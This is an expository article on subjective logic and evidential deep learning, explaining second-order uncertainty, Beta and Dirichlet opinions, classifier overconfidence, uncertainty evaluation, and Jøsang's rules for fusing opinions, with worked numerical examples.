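# Subjective logic and evidential deep learning: measuring a neural network's uncertainty

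## Uncertainty about a probability, and how classifiers express it

Subjective logic is a calculus for reasoning with opinions that record both what the evidence supports and how much evidence there is. The computer scientist Audun Jøsang introduced it in 1997. Evidential deep learning (EDL), which dates from 2018, uses the same mathematics to train neural networks that output an answer and a measure of how little evidence supports it. Both methods address a limit of ordinary probability that can be shown with two coins.

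Suppose someone has tossed one coin 1,000 times and counted 500 heads, while nobody has ever tossed a second coin or knows whether it is fair. The natural probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. If both then land heads, the estimate for the first coin should hardly change, while the estimate for the second should change a good deal. The number 0.5 doesn't show this difference. The coins differ in what philosophers call the weight of evidence, as opposed to its balance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) quotes John Maynard Keynes, who wrote that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way it leaves "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion".

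Defenders of the single number reply that the difference between the coins shows up in how far each probability would shift after another toss, a property known as resilience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but adds that resilience cannot justify many people's preference for betting on the coin with the long record. One alternative replaces the number with a set of probabilities, which contains only 0.5 for the first coin and every value from 0 to 1 for the second. Subjective logic and evidential networks instead use a probability distribution over the possible values of the probability.

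### Distributions over probabilities

A first-order distribution assigns a probability to each outcome. A second-order distribution assigns probability to first-order distributions, and so expresses doubt about which of them is right. In machine learning, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) defines a first-order predictor as one that maps each input to a single distribution over the possible answers, and a second-order predictor as one that maps each input to a distribution over such distributions, or to a set of them.

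For a coin, the usual second-order distribution is the Beta. It has two positive parameters, α₁ for heads and α₂ for tails, and its density at a chance of heads p is proportional to

p^(α₁−1) × (1−p)^(α₂−1).

The total strength is S = α₁ + α₂. The mean is α₁/S and the variance is α₁α₂ / (S²(S+1)), so with the mean fixed, a larger S gives a narrower distribution. By Bayes' rule, observing a head multiplies the density by p, which raises the first exponent by one. Observing a tail multiplies it by 1 − p, which raises the second exponent by one, so after N₁ heads and N₂ tails the parameters are α₁ + N₁ and α₂ + N₂.

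Both coins start with a flat prior, Beta(1, 1). The second coin has not been tossed, so it keeps that distribution, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.29. After 500 heads and 500 tails, the first coin's distribution is Beta(501, 501), which has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.016. One more head would raise the first coin's mean to 502/1003, or 0.5005, and the second coin's to 2/3.

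With K possible answers instead of two, the Beta becomes the Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter αₖ per class. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021), a survey of evidential methods, gives its density at a probability vector (π₁, …, π_K) as proportional to the product of the terms πₖ^(αₖ−1). If S is the sum of the parameters, class k has mean αₖ/S and variance αₖ(S−αₖ) / (S²(S+1)). Updating again adds the observed counts to the parameters. For example, if three classes start at (1, 1, 1), observing six cases of the first class, three of the second and none of the third gives (7, 4, 1), with S = 12 and means of about 0.58, 0.33 and 0.08. A Dirichlet with parameters (70, 40, 10) has the same means, but the standard deviation for the first class is 0.045 instead of 0.14.

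The flat starting point is not a perfectly neutral choice. A distribution that is flat over the chance of heads is not flat over the average number of tosses until the first head, which is the reciprocal of that chance. Yet ignorance about one would seem to be ignorance about the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument of this form against using any single distribution to represent suspended judgement. The choice of starting point determines the answer when there are no tosses, but hardly matters after 1,000.

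The two coins also illustrate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome and cannot be removed by more data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge and should shrink as data accumulates. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) split the variance of a prediction into these two parts. The aleatoric part is the variance of the outcome under each plausible model, averaged over those models, and the epistemic part is the variance of the predicted mean across them. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the total variance is 0.25 for both coins. For the coin without a record, 0.083 of that is epistemic and 0.167 is aleatoric. For the coin with 1,000 tosses, only 0.00025 is epistemic and the rest is aleatoric.

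The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the model. A die roll is random to anyone who ignores the die's motion, but someone who could measure that motion exactly could in principle predict the result. Haußmann and colleagues make an exception for quantum randomness, which no richer model could remove, according to the standard theory. In most classification problems, though, uncertainty described as "irreducible" is irreducible only for the given inputs and family of models.

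An older formalism, Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer's theory of evidence, represents ignorance without a second-order distribution. A person using it divides one unit of belief mass among single answers and sets of answers. Suppose an animal in a blurred photograph is a cat, a dog or a fox, and the evidence puts mass 0.4 on cat, 0.1 on dog, 0.2 on "dog or fox" and 0.3 on "any of them". That last 0.3 favours no answer over another. The belief in an answer is the total mass on sets that lie inside it, which is 0.4 for cat and 0.1 for dog. Its plausibility is the total mass on sets compatible with it, which is 0.7 for cat and 0.6 for dog. Belief and plausibility serve as lower and upper bounds on the answer's probability. For the coin nobody has tossed, all the mass can sit on "heads or tails", which gives heads a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Opinions in subjective logic use only the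 masses on single answers and on "any of them", which are converted into Beta and Dirichlet parameters.

### What a classifier's probabilities leave out

A neural classifier computes one unbounded score per class, z₁ to z_K, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is a first-order distribution that depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, and any information in the overall level of the scores is lost. An even split between two classes can therefore mean that the input is truly ambiguous or that the training data contained nothing like it. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that people often mistake softmax outputs for the model's confidence,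 when a model can be uncertain even with a high softmax output.

A classifier can be highly confident even on unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by an ever larger factor, it eventually stays inside a single region. There the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to the factor, the exponentials in softmax magnify them, and the largest probability tends to 1. The theorem covers almost every starting input, provided that no two classes share the same linear coefficients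 in a region, which should almost always be true after ordinary training. It does not apply directly to images, because their pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks built from radial basis functions, which respond only near stored examples, give almost uniform probabilities far from the data, so softmax alone does not cause the overconfidence.

Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly a prediction fits the observed label. The standard loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the correct class. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. Another is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and a target with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) explain in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty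 Estimation using Deep Ensembles* that both are proper scoring rules, which means that predicting the true probability gives the best average result. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, no forecast beats 0.7 on average. Labels alone can therefore teach a network first-order probabilities, at least in regions where labels are plentiful.

A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that penalises some solutions for reasons other than their fit to the labels. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights. Evidential methods mostly penalise distance from a flat Dirichlet, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, this is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over the outcomes, or the corresponding integral for densities. It is zero only when P and Q are the same, and it is not symmetric. If P is (0.9, 0.1) and Q is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence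 is 0.37, but swapping them gives 0.51.

The counting rule for coins can also be derived by minimising a sum that includes a KL divergence. For each second-order distribution Q over the chance of heads, take the average cross-entropy of chances drawn from Q, summed over the tosses, and add the KL divergence from Q to the starting distribution. The Q with the lowest total is exactly the posterior of Bayes' rule, so for the coins it matches the result of adding counts to a Beta. A different weight on the KL divergence gives a different answer. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) use the general form of this equivalence with Bayes' rule in their analysis of evidential losses, where the divergence term serves as the prior.

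### Many predictions from one input

Before evidential networks, the main way to get a second-order distribution was to collect predictions from many versions of a network. A Bayesian neural network places a probability distribution over the weights and updates it on the training data. To predict, it draws several sets of weights, runs the input through the network with each set, and averages the outputs. Exact updating is infeasible for networks of useful size, so practitioners approximate it. The variational approximations that Gal and Ghahramani discuss double the number of parameters.

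Dropout sampling is easier to set up. Dropout is a training technique that switches off units at random, and Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with it amounts to approximate Bayesian inference. Their method keeps switching off units at random at prediction time, runs the input through the network T times, and takes the mean and spread of the outputs. It works on existing networks trained with dropout. The T passes can run in parallel, but they still take T times as much computation as one pass.

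A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several networks trained separately. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks by default, each with its own random initial weights and its own random ordering of the same data. They found that these two sources of randomness were enough, and that giving each network a different resample of the data made results worse. Five networks need five times as much computation for training and prediction as one network, and five times as much storage.

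In each case, disagreement is used as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both assign 0.5 to each of two classes, their average is an even split and there is no disagreement. If one instead assigns probability 1 to the first class and the other assigns probability 1 to the second, the average is the same, but all of the uncertainty comes from disagreement. Researchers quantify this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two, known as mutual information, is the epistemic part.

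Disagreement between networks is an imperfect proxy for uncertainty, because networks can be wrong in the same way. Haußmann and colleagues note that ensemble members may settle on similar functions and so understate the uncertainty. In their toy regression, a Bayesian network and an ensemble trained to keep its members apart both gave intervals with about the right coverage within the range of the training data, but not beyond it. Ulmer and colleagues give an example with petal measurements from three species of iris. At a point roughly equidistant from the three species, with no data nearby, 50 ensemble members and 50 dropout samples still favoured two of them, while a network that outputs Dirichlet parameters gave an almost flat distribution. This is only one point in a small dataset, but it illustrates the appeal of evidential deep learning, which produces a second-order distribution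 from one network in one pass.

### Testing an uncertainty score

There is no known correct value of epistemic uncertainty for a photograph, so researchers test whether an uncertainty score is useful for some task. In misclassification detection, the score should be higher on inputs that the classifier gets wrong than on those it gets right. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it should be higher on inputs from a different source than the training data, such as photographs of clothing shown to a classifier of handwritten digits. In selective classification, the classifier abstains on the inputs with the highest scores, and researchers measure its accuracy on the rest. If the score is useful, accuracy rises as the share of abstentions grows. A common summary is the area under the curve of accuracy against that share.

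The usual measure for the two detection tasks is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the rate of correct alarms against the rate of false alarms as the threshold varies. The AUROC equals the chance that a random positive case, say an OOD input, scores higher than a random negative one. If two OOD inputs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two familiar ones score 0.6 and 0.2, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not require choosing a threshold, and a detector cannot do well on it by always guessing the more common case.

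Because the AUROC depends only on order, a score can rank inputs well even when its values are misleading. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a digit classifier, which assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. Real digits scored higher still, so ranking inputs by that probability separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The ranking was weaker when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the training data. For a program trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, the AUROC was 0.80 on tweets and 0.61 on blog posts, whose style is closer to newswire. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, a 2021 paper, lists published AUROCs from about 0.73 to 0.99 for plain softmax probabilities, which makes them a respectable baseline for new methods,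 and one that requires no extra computation.

A classifier has good reason to abstain on an ambiguous input even if it has seen thousands like it, so Hofman and colleagues rank inputs by total uncertainty for selective classification. For OOD detection, they rank them by epistemic uncertainty. In their benchmark on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a single ordinary network was highly competitive at deciding when to abstain, but a deep ensemble clearly beat it at spotting images from very different sources.

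## Subjective logic opinions and their Beta and Dirichlet equivalents, 1997 to 2022

Subjective logic started as an attempt to model trust. In *Subjective Logic*, Jøsang (2016) recalls a 1996 doctoral project that needed a formal representation of trust. None of the existing models seemed adequate, so Jøsang made one. Jøsang published a first version in 1997 as *Artificial Reasoning with Subjective Logic* and a fuller one in 2001 as *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*.

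In the 2001 paper, Jøsang objected that standard logic treats every proposition as true or false, even though nobody can be absolutely certain which it is and every judgement is made by an individual. Jøsang proposed a logic that assigns uncertain measures to precise propositions, whereas fuzzy logic assigns exact measures to vague ones, such as "the room is warm".

*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2013), a draft of the later book, explains why probabilities alone were not enough. Because probabilities must add up to one, an analyst has to put a number on every possibility, even without any basis for it. Adding a third truth value, "undefined", doesn't solve the problem. In Stephen Kleene's three-valued logic, joining any number of undefined propositions with "and" gives another undefined one. The claim that a fair coin will land heads on all n tosses therefore stays undefined, even though it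 becomes practically false as n grows. Jøsang wanted a calculus in which people could say "I don't know" and still get sensible numbers.

### Binomial opinions

Jøsang started from Shafer's belief masses and, for any proposition x, sorted them into three totals that add up to one. Belief b is the same total as in Shafer's theory, disbelief d is the mass on sets that exclude x, and uncertainty u is the rest. For the blurred photograph, the proposition "it is a dog" has b = 0.1, d = 0.4 (the mass on cat) and u = 0.5 (0.2 on "dog or fox" plus 0.3 on "any of them").

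A binomial opinion is the quadruple (b, d, u, a), where a is the base rate, the probability of x before there is any evidence. The opinion's projected probability is

P = b + a·u.

The base rate sets how much of the uncommitted mass counts towards x. In 1997 an opinion was just the triple (b, d, u), with no base rate, as Dezert, Tchamova and colleagues recount in *Can we trust subjective logic for information fusion?* (2014). Jøsang added it in 2001 under the name "relative atomicity" and calculated it by counting possibilities. For the dog, half of the 0.2 on two animals and a third of the 0.3 on three animals go to x, so P = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. The base rate is therefore (0.3 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.4. Later work, including *Belief Calculus*, defines the base rate more broadly as the belief held in the absence of evidence, so it can also come from background knowledge, such as how common a disease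 is.

Since b, d and u add up to one, an opinion is a point in a triangle with corners for full belief, full disbelief and full uncertainty. The bottom edge, where u = 0, is an ordinary probability scale. P is the point where this edge meets a line through the opinion, drawn parallel to the line from the top corner to the point a on the bottom edge. A vacuous opinion, (0, 0, 1, a), sits at the top corner and projects to the base rate. A dogmatic opinion lies on the bottom edge and behaves like a plain probability. The two bottom corners correspond to "true" and "false" in ordinary logic.

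Jøsang's main example was a puzzle from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather win $100 on red than on black, but would also rather win it on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than black and the second implies the reverse. As opinions, red is (1/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3) and black is (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1/2). Both project to 1/3, but only black has uncertainty mass. Jøsang ranks opinions by projected probability and breaks ties in favour of less uncertainty, which yields both popular choices. This agreement is weak evidence for the tie-break rule, because Jøsang cites Ellsberg's findings to justify it.

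With K possible answers, the usual multinomial opinion gives each answer k a belief mass bₖ and a base rate aₖ, plus a single shared uncertainty mass u. The belief masses and u sum to one, as do the base rates, and the projected probability of answer k is Pₖ = bₖ + aₖ·u. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) uses the term "hyper-opinion" for an opinion that also puts mass on sets such as "dog or fox". It reduces a hyper-opinion to a multinomial one by dividing each set's mass among its members in proportion to their base rates. With equal base rates, the photograph's belief masses become 0.4 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for fox, with u still 0.3. The projected probabilities remain 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but the reduced opinion no longer shows that some of the evidence did not distinguish dogs from foxes.

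### From evidence to opinion

What made opinions useful for statistics, and later for neural networks, is a translation between them and Beta distributions. Suppose an observer has seen r cases in favour of x and s against. The starting assumption also counts for W observations, a number called the prior weight, and the base rate divides these between x and its negation. The Beta parameters are

α₁ = r + aW and α₂ = s + (1 − a)W.

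Splitting the prior weight W among the outcomes in proportion to their base rates keeps the probabilities summing to 1 when there are more than two outcomes. If an observer of a process with three outcomes instead started with one imaginary case for and one against each outcome, each would have an initial probability of 1/2, and the total would be 1.5. With W = 2 and a base rate of 1/3 for each outcome, each starts at 1/3.

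The derivation requires the opinion's projected probability to equal the mean of the Beta distribution:

b + a·u = (r + aW)/(r + s + W) = r/(r + s + W) + a·W/(r + s + W).

Matching the terms with and without a gives the mapping:

b = r/(r + s + W), d = s/(r + s + W), u = W/(r + s + W).

Jøsang, who fixed W at 2, justified this solution by requiring b to rise with r, d to rise with s, and u to fall as either grows. Those conditions alone leave other solutions open. With a = 0.5, for instance, the masses (r + 0.5)/(r + s + 2), (s + 0.5)/(r + s + 2) and 1/(r + s + 2) also satisfy them, though they leave an observer with no evidence only half uncertain. The mapping becomes the only solution if b and u may depend on the evidence but not on the base rate, because the equation then has to hold for every value of a. (The constants differ between Jøsang's papers, which critics later held against the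 theory.)

Take 8 observations in favour and 2 against, with W = 2 and a = 0.5. Then b = 8/12, d = 2/12 and u = 2/12, so the opinion is (0.667, 0.167, 0.167, 0.5) and its projected probability is 0.667 + 0.083 = 0.75. The equivalent distribution is Beta(9, 3), which has the same mean. If the base rate were 0.1 instead, the masses would stay as they are and the projected probability would fall to 0.683. Here is how the opinion changes with the amount of evidence:

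| For, against | b | d | u | Projected probability | Standard deviation of the Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| 8, 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80, 20 | 0.784 | 0.196 | 0.020 | 0.794 | 0.040 |
| 500, 500 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.016 |

The first and last rows are the two coins from the start.

An opinion can also be converted back into observation counts, with r = W·b/u and s = W·d/u, provided u is not zero. A dogmatic opinion, where u = 0, would need infinitely many observations. Jøsang therefore suggested excluding such opinions, and added in the 2013 draft that practical opinions should always keep some uncertainty mass, since nobody has infinite evidence.

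For K answers, with rₖ observations of answer k, the Dirichlet parameters are αₖ = rₖ + aₖW. If S is their sum, then bₖ = rₖ/S and u = W/S.

The link to standard distributions attracted Lance Kaplan, who later co-authored the 2018 method of evidential deep learning. In the foreword to Jøsang's 2016 book, Kaplan wrote that Bayesian methods can be checked in simulations, whereas belief theories usually rest on anecdotal examples. Kaplan also reported having seen no statistical verification of any belief theory. Subjective logic seemed to make such verification possible, because an opinion that is also a Beta distribution yields testable predictions.

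### Prior weight with many classes

With two answers and equal base rates, W = 2 gives the flat distribution Beta(1, 1), the starting point used for the coins. This extends to K answers in two ways. Keeping W = 2 starts each Dirichlet parameter at 2/K. Setting W = K starts each parameter at 1, which makes the Dirichlet flat.

The choice of prior weight W matters a great deal when the number of classes K is large. Suppose there are 100 classes with equal base rates, and the first ten observations all fall in the same class. With W = 2, that class has a projected probability of 10.02/12, or 0.835, and the uncertainty mass is 0.167. With W = 100, the projected probability is 11/110, or 0.10, and the uncertainty mass is 0.91. The same data can therefore give very different uncertainty masses, so the mass means little unless the prior weight is reported with it. With 1,000 classes and W = 1,000,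 ten observations of one class would raise its projected probability only to 0.011.

With a prior weight of W = 2 spread over 100 classes, the "vacuous" opinion gives a high probability that a few classes dominate, although it doesn't favour any particular ones. Before any evidence, it implies a 34% chance that the first two observations will share a class, compared with 2% under the flat Dirichlet.

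In *Inference with Multinomial Data: Why to Weaken the Prior Strength* (2011), de Campos and Benavoli compared raw observed frequencies with the common Bayesian estimators by mean squared error. They found that the raw frequencies become preferable as the number of categories grows, and proposed weakening the prior as a remedy.

In *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (2022), Jøsang, Cho and Chen proposed a dynamic prior weight as a compromise. It equals K when there is no evidence and falls quickly towards a constant, typically 2, as evidence comes in. A vacuous opinion with equal base rates then matches the flat Dirichlet, yet a few observations can still move an opinion over 100 classes. However, the result no longer comes from applying Bayes' rule to one fixed prior, because Bayes' rule would add the counts to unchanged initial parameters, while the dynamic weight shrinks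 those parameters as evidence comes in. Evidential networks mostly use the simpler W = K, which makes their uncertainty mass K/S.

### What the mapping assumes

The mapping treats ignorance as a shortage of observations, so conflicting evidence doesn't raise the uncertainty mass u. After 500 heads and 500 tails, u is 0.002. Jøsang and colleagues call missing evidence "vacuity" and conflicting evidence "dissonance". The mapping also requires every kind of knowledge to be expressed as an equivalent number of observations. Someone who has carefully measured a coin's balance may be quite sure of its chance of heads without tossing it, but can express this only as a number of imaginary tosses.

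The idea that r and s count evidence is even harder to defend for events that happen only once. Jøsang's example is the claim that Lee Harvey Oswald killed President Kennedy. Jøsang argued that an observer who puts 0.5 on belief and 0.5 on disbelief is really totally uncertain, and should put everything on u. For such events, Jøsang would cancel belief against disbelief and move the mass to uncertainty, keeping the projected probability fixed. Applied to the opinion (0.667, 0.167, 0.167, 0.5), this gives (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5), which still projects to 0.75. But under the mapping, the evidence changes from 8 cases for and 2 against to 2 for and none against, although nothing new has been observed.

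A second assumption is that uncertainty follows a Beta or Dirichlet distribution. Suppose a coin comes from a bag in which half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. The correct second-order distribution has two spikes, at 0.2 and 0.8. The Beta with the same mean and variance has both parameters at 0.89 and is almost flat, so it spreads probability over values that no coin in the bag has. Ellsberg's urn is a problem for the Dirichlet because the share of red is known exactly, while the split between black and yellow is completely unknown. A Dirichlet has a single total strength for all its classes, and a multinomial opinion has a single u, so neither can represent this difference. A hyper-opinion can, by placing mass on "black or yellow".

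The Beta reading also competes with the older view of belief masses as bounds. On that view, the opinion with b = 0.667 and d = 0.167 puts the probability of x between b = 0.667 and 1 − d = 0.833. Jøsang rejected this in 2001, arguing that nobody can determine the probability of a real event, or bounds on it, with certainty. Dezert and colleagues call his position unconventional and disputable, because the lower and upper limits of every subjective probability consistent with the belief masses can be computed from those masses. They add that two bounds do not determine the shape of a density, so the Beta is an extra assumption.

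The interval from b to 1 − d contains exactly the projected probabilities that some base rate between 0 and 1 would produce. Treating it as a range for the unknown chance itself is incompatible with Jøsang's mapping. Beta(9, 3) puts only about 49% of its probability between 0.667 and 0.833, and after 80 cases for and 20 against, the corresponding interval holds only about a fifth of the probability. The mismatch grows with more evidence because the interval's width, u, is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observations, while the Beta's standard deviation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that number.

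## Rules for combining opinions, and the dispute over them, 1997 to 2018

Suppose Ann has ordered from a supplier ten times and received eight deliveries on time, while Ben has ordered four times and received one on time. With a prior weight of 2, Ann's opinion that the next delivery will be on time is (0.667, 0.167, 0.167) and Ben's is (0.167, 0.5, 0.333). Both use a base rate of 0.5, so their projected probabilities are 0.75 and 0.333. Subjective logic has several rules for merging, or "fusing", two opinions. Which rule to use depends largely on whether Ann and Ben are describing the same deliveries.

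### Cumulative fusion

If Ann and Ben ordered separately, they can pool their records. Together they have nine deliveries on time and five late, which gives the opinion (0.563, 0.313, 0.125) and a projected probability of 0.625. Cumulative fusion gets this result directly from the two opinions:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/K, d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁)/K, u = u₁u₂/K, where K = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂.

Jøsang published this rule in 1997 as the "consensus" rule. Its derivation is short. Since b/u equals r/W, adding the observation counts amounts to adding these ratios:

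b/u = b₁/u₁ + b₂/u₂ and d/u = d₁/u₁ + d₂/u₂.

The masses must sum to one, so 1/u = 1 + b/u + d/u. Ann's b/u and d/u are 4 and 1, and Ben's are 0.5 and 1.5, so the combined ratios are 4.5 and 2.5. Then 1/u is 8, so u is 0.125 and b is 0.563.

The prior weight W cancels out, and *Categories of Belief Fusion* (Jøsang, 2018) shows this for any number of sources. If W were 1, the same two opinions would represent half as many deliveries, but the fused opinion would be the same. W cancels only if both sources use the same value. With more than two answers, it would not cancel under the dynamic prior weight that Jøsang and colleagues later proposed, because sources with different amounts of evidence would have different weights.

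A vacuous opinion adds nothing under this rule, and the order of fusion doesn't matter. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (Jøsang, 2007) describes how to reverse the rule and remove one source's contribution from a fused opinion. In the example, subtracting Ben's one punctual and three late deliveries from the total gives back Ann's opinion.

### When the sources share evidence

Cumulative fusion counts shared evidence twice. If two people both reported Ann's ten deliveries, it would treat them as twenty and cut the uncertainty mass from 0.167 to 0.091. Jøsang, Diaz and Rifqi (2010), in *Cumulative and Averaging Fusion of Beliefs*, therefore keep the cumulative rule for independent opinions and use an averaging rule for dependent ones:

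b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁)/(u₁ + u₂), u = 2u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂).

This averages the counts instead of adding them. Ann and Ben's averaged counts are 4.5 deliveries on time and 2.5 late, which gives the opinion (0.5, 0.278, 0.222). Fusing two identical opinions gives the same opinion. Jøsang's example is a jury, where a larger jury has no more evidence because all its members heard the same case.

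Under averaging, a source that knows nothing still affects the result. Fusing Ann's opinion with a vacuous one gives (0.571, 0.143, 0.286), which is less certain than Ann's. Jøsang considers this suitable for a survey in which a lack of opinions should lower confidence in the result. Weighted fusion avoids it by weighting each source's counts by its confidence, 1 − u:

b = (b₁(1 − u₁)u₂ + b₂(1 − u₂)u₁)/(u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂),

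u = (2 − u₁ − u₂)u₁u₂/(u₁ + u₂ − 2u₁u₂),

with d following the same pattern as b. Ann's weight is 0.833 and Ben's 0.667, and the result is (0.524, 0.262, 0.214). A vacuous opinion has no weight. Jøsang recommends this rule for experts, such as doctors, when those with no view on a case should leave it to the others.

Neither averaging rule handles partial overlap well. Suppose Ben had watched only four deliveries, all of them among Ann's ten. Ann's opinion would already contain all the evidence, yet both rules would give a result worth about seven deliveries, with more uncertainty than Ann's opinion. Counting each delivery once would be correct, but that requires knowing which deliveries they both watched, and the opinions don't contain this information.

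### Dempster's rule

Dempster's rule, from the theory of evidence, multiplies masses. Each mass in one opinion meets each mass in the other, and the product goes to whatever the two have in common. Belief times belief counts as belief, and so does belief times uncertainty. Belief times disbelief is a contradiction, so the rule discards it and rescales the rest:

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/(1 − C), d = (d₁d₂ + d₁u₂ + u₁d₂)/(1 − C), u = u₁u₂/(1 − C),

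where C = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂ is the conflict. For Ann and Ben, C is 0.361 and the result is (0.565, 0.348, 0.087). The rule assumes independent sources, and like cumulative fusion it counts shared evidence twice.

Lotfi Zadeh published the best-known counterexample to Dempster's rule in 1984. Two doctors diagnose the same patient. One assigns a belief of 0.99 to disease A and 0.01 to disease B. The other assigns 0.99 to disease C and 0.01 to disease B. Dempster's rule discards A and C and gives B a belief of 1, although both doctors thought B very unlikely.

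Jøsang answers that the rule suits a different task, which subjective logic calls constraint fusion. If the same numbers describe two friends' preferences among three films, the second film is the only one that both will accept. Jøsang restricts the rule to preferences and to hints guaranteed to be true. If the conflict is total, the rule divides by zero, which Jøsang takes to mean that the friends see no film. The defence is reasonable, but the film example also shows that the rule is sensitive to small changes in the numbers. When Jøsang lowered each friend's 0.99 to 0.98 and moved the difference to uncertainty, the second film's mass fell from 1 to 0.015.

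Disagreement between sources does not increase uncertainty under any of these rules, but it can under consensus and compromise fusion. For each side of the question, this rule first keeps the smaller of the two sources' masses as agreed. It then multiplies the remaining masses, assigns the product of leftover belief and leftover disbelief to uncertainty, and rescales the unagreed part so that all the masses sum to one.

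| Rule | b | d | u | Projected probability | Equivalent deliveries, on time and late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 0.563 | 0.313 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 9 and 5 |
| Averaging | 0.500 | 0.278 | 0.222 | 0.611 | 4.5 and 2.5 |
| Weighted | 0.524 | 0.262 | 0.214 | 0.631 | 4.9 and 2.4 |
| Constraint (Dempster) | 0.565 | 0.348 | 0.087 | 0.609 | 13 and 8 |
| Consensus and compromise | 0.429 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.587 | 2.7 and 1.6 |

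The projected probabilities differ by less than 0.05, but the largest uncertainty mass u is more than three times the smallest. Anyone who uses u to decide whether to act or collect more data therefore has to choose the rule carefully.

Jøsang, Costa and Blasch (2013), in *Determining Model Correctness for Situations of Belief Fusion*, argued that no single rule can suit every situation. In his 2018 article, Jøsang turns this into questions for the analyst about whether total conflict should have a solution, whether two equal opinions should give the same opinion back, and whether a vacuous opinion should affect the result. These questions concern the behaviour an analyst wants from the rule more than facts about the sources, and Jøsang accepts that the kind of result wanted can influence the choice. The framework is therefore hard to refute by example, because a bad result can always be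 blamed on choosing the wrong rule.

### More than two sources

Cumulative fusion extends easily to many sources, because they can be added in any order. Averaging fusion can't be extended by adding sources one at a time. If two sources are fused first, the third gets half of the weight, because the intermediate opinion doesn't show how many sources it combines. Weighted fusion has the same problem, because the intermediate opinion has its own confidence rather than the combined weight of its sources. Dempster's rule does extend to many sources, but subjective logic adds base rates to it, and when these differ, the fused base rate depends on the order of fusion.

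Van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, worked on detecting misbehaviour in vehicle networks and needed to fuse many sources at once. They defined multi-source versions of weighted, constraint, and consensus and compromise fusion. They also corrected formulas for cumulative and averaging fusion that Jøsang, Wang and Zhang had published in 2017. For binomial opinions from N sources, four of the rules take a simple form in terms of b/u:

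- cumulative: b/u = Σ bᵢ/uᵢ
- averaging: b/u = (1/N) Σ bᵢ/uᵢ
- weighted: b/u = Σ (1 − uᵢ)bᵢ/uᵢ divided by Σ (1 − uᵢ)
- constraint: 1 + b/u = the product of the terms (1 + bᵢ/uᵢ)

The same formulas hold for d/u, and u follows from the requirement that the masses sum to one.

Van der Heijden and colleagues tried the rules on three opinions with base rate 0.5: (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.2). The projected probability was 0.721 with cumulative fusion, 0.673 with averaging, 0.708 with weighting, 0.777 with constraint fusion and 0.723 with consensus and compromise. Averaging the opinions two at a time would have given 0.718 when starting with the first two and 0.631 when starting with the last two.

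David Köhler's work with an implementation revealed the error in the 2017 formulas. If two sources were dogmatic and a third was not, the formulas divided by zero. The corrected version drops every source with finite evidence if any source is dogmatic. This is consistent with the mapping, in which a dogmatic opinion stands for infinitely many observations, but it lets one overconfident source override any number of careful ones.

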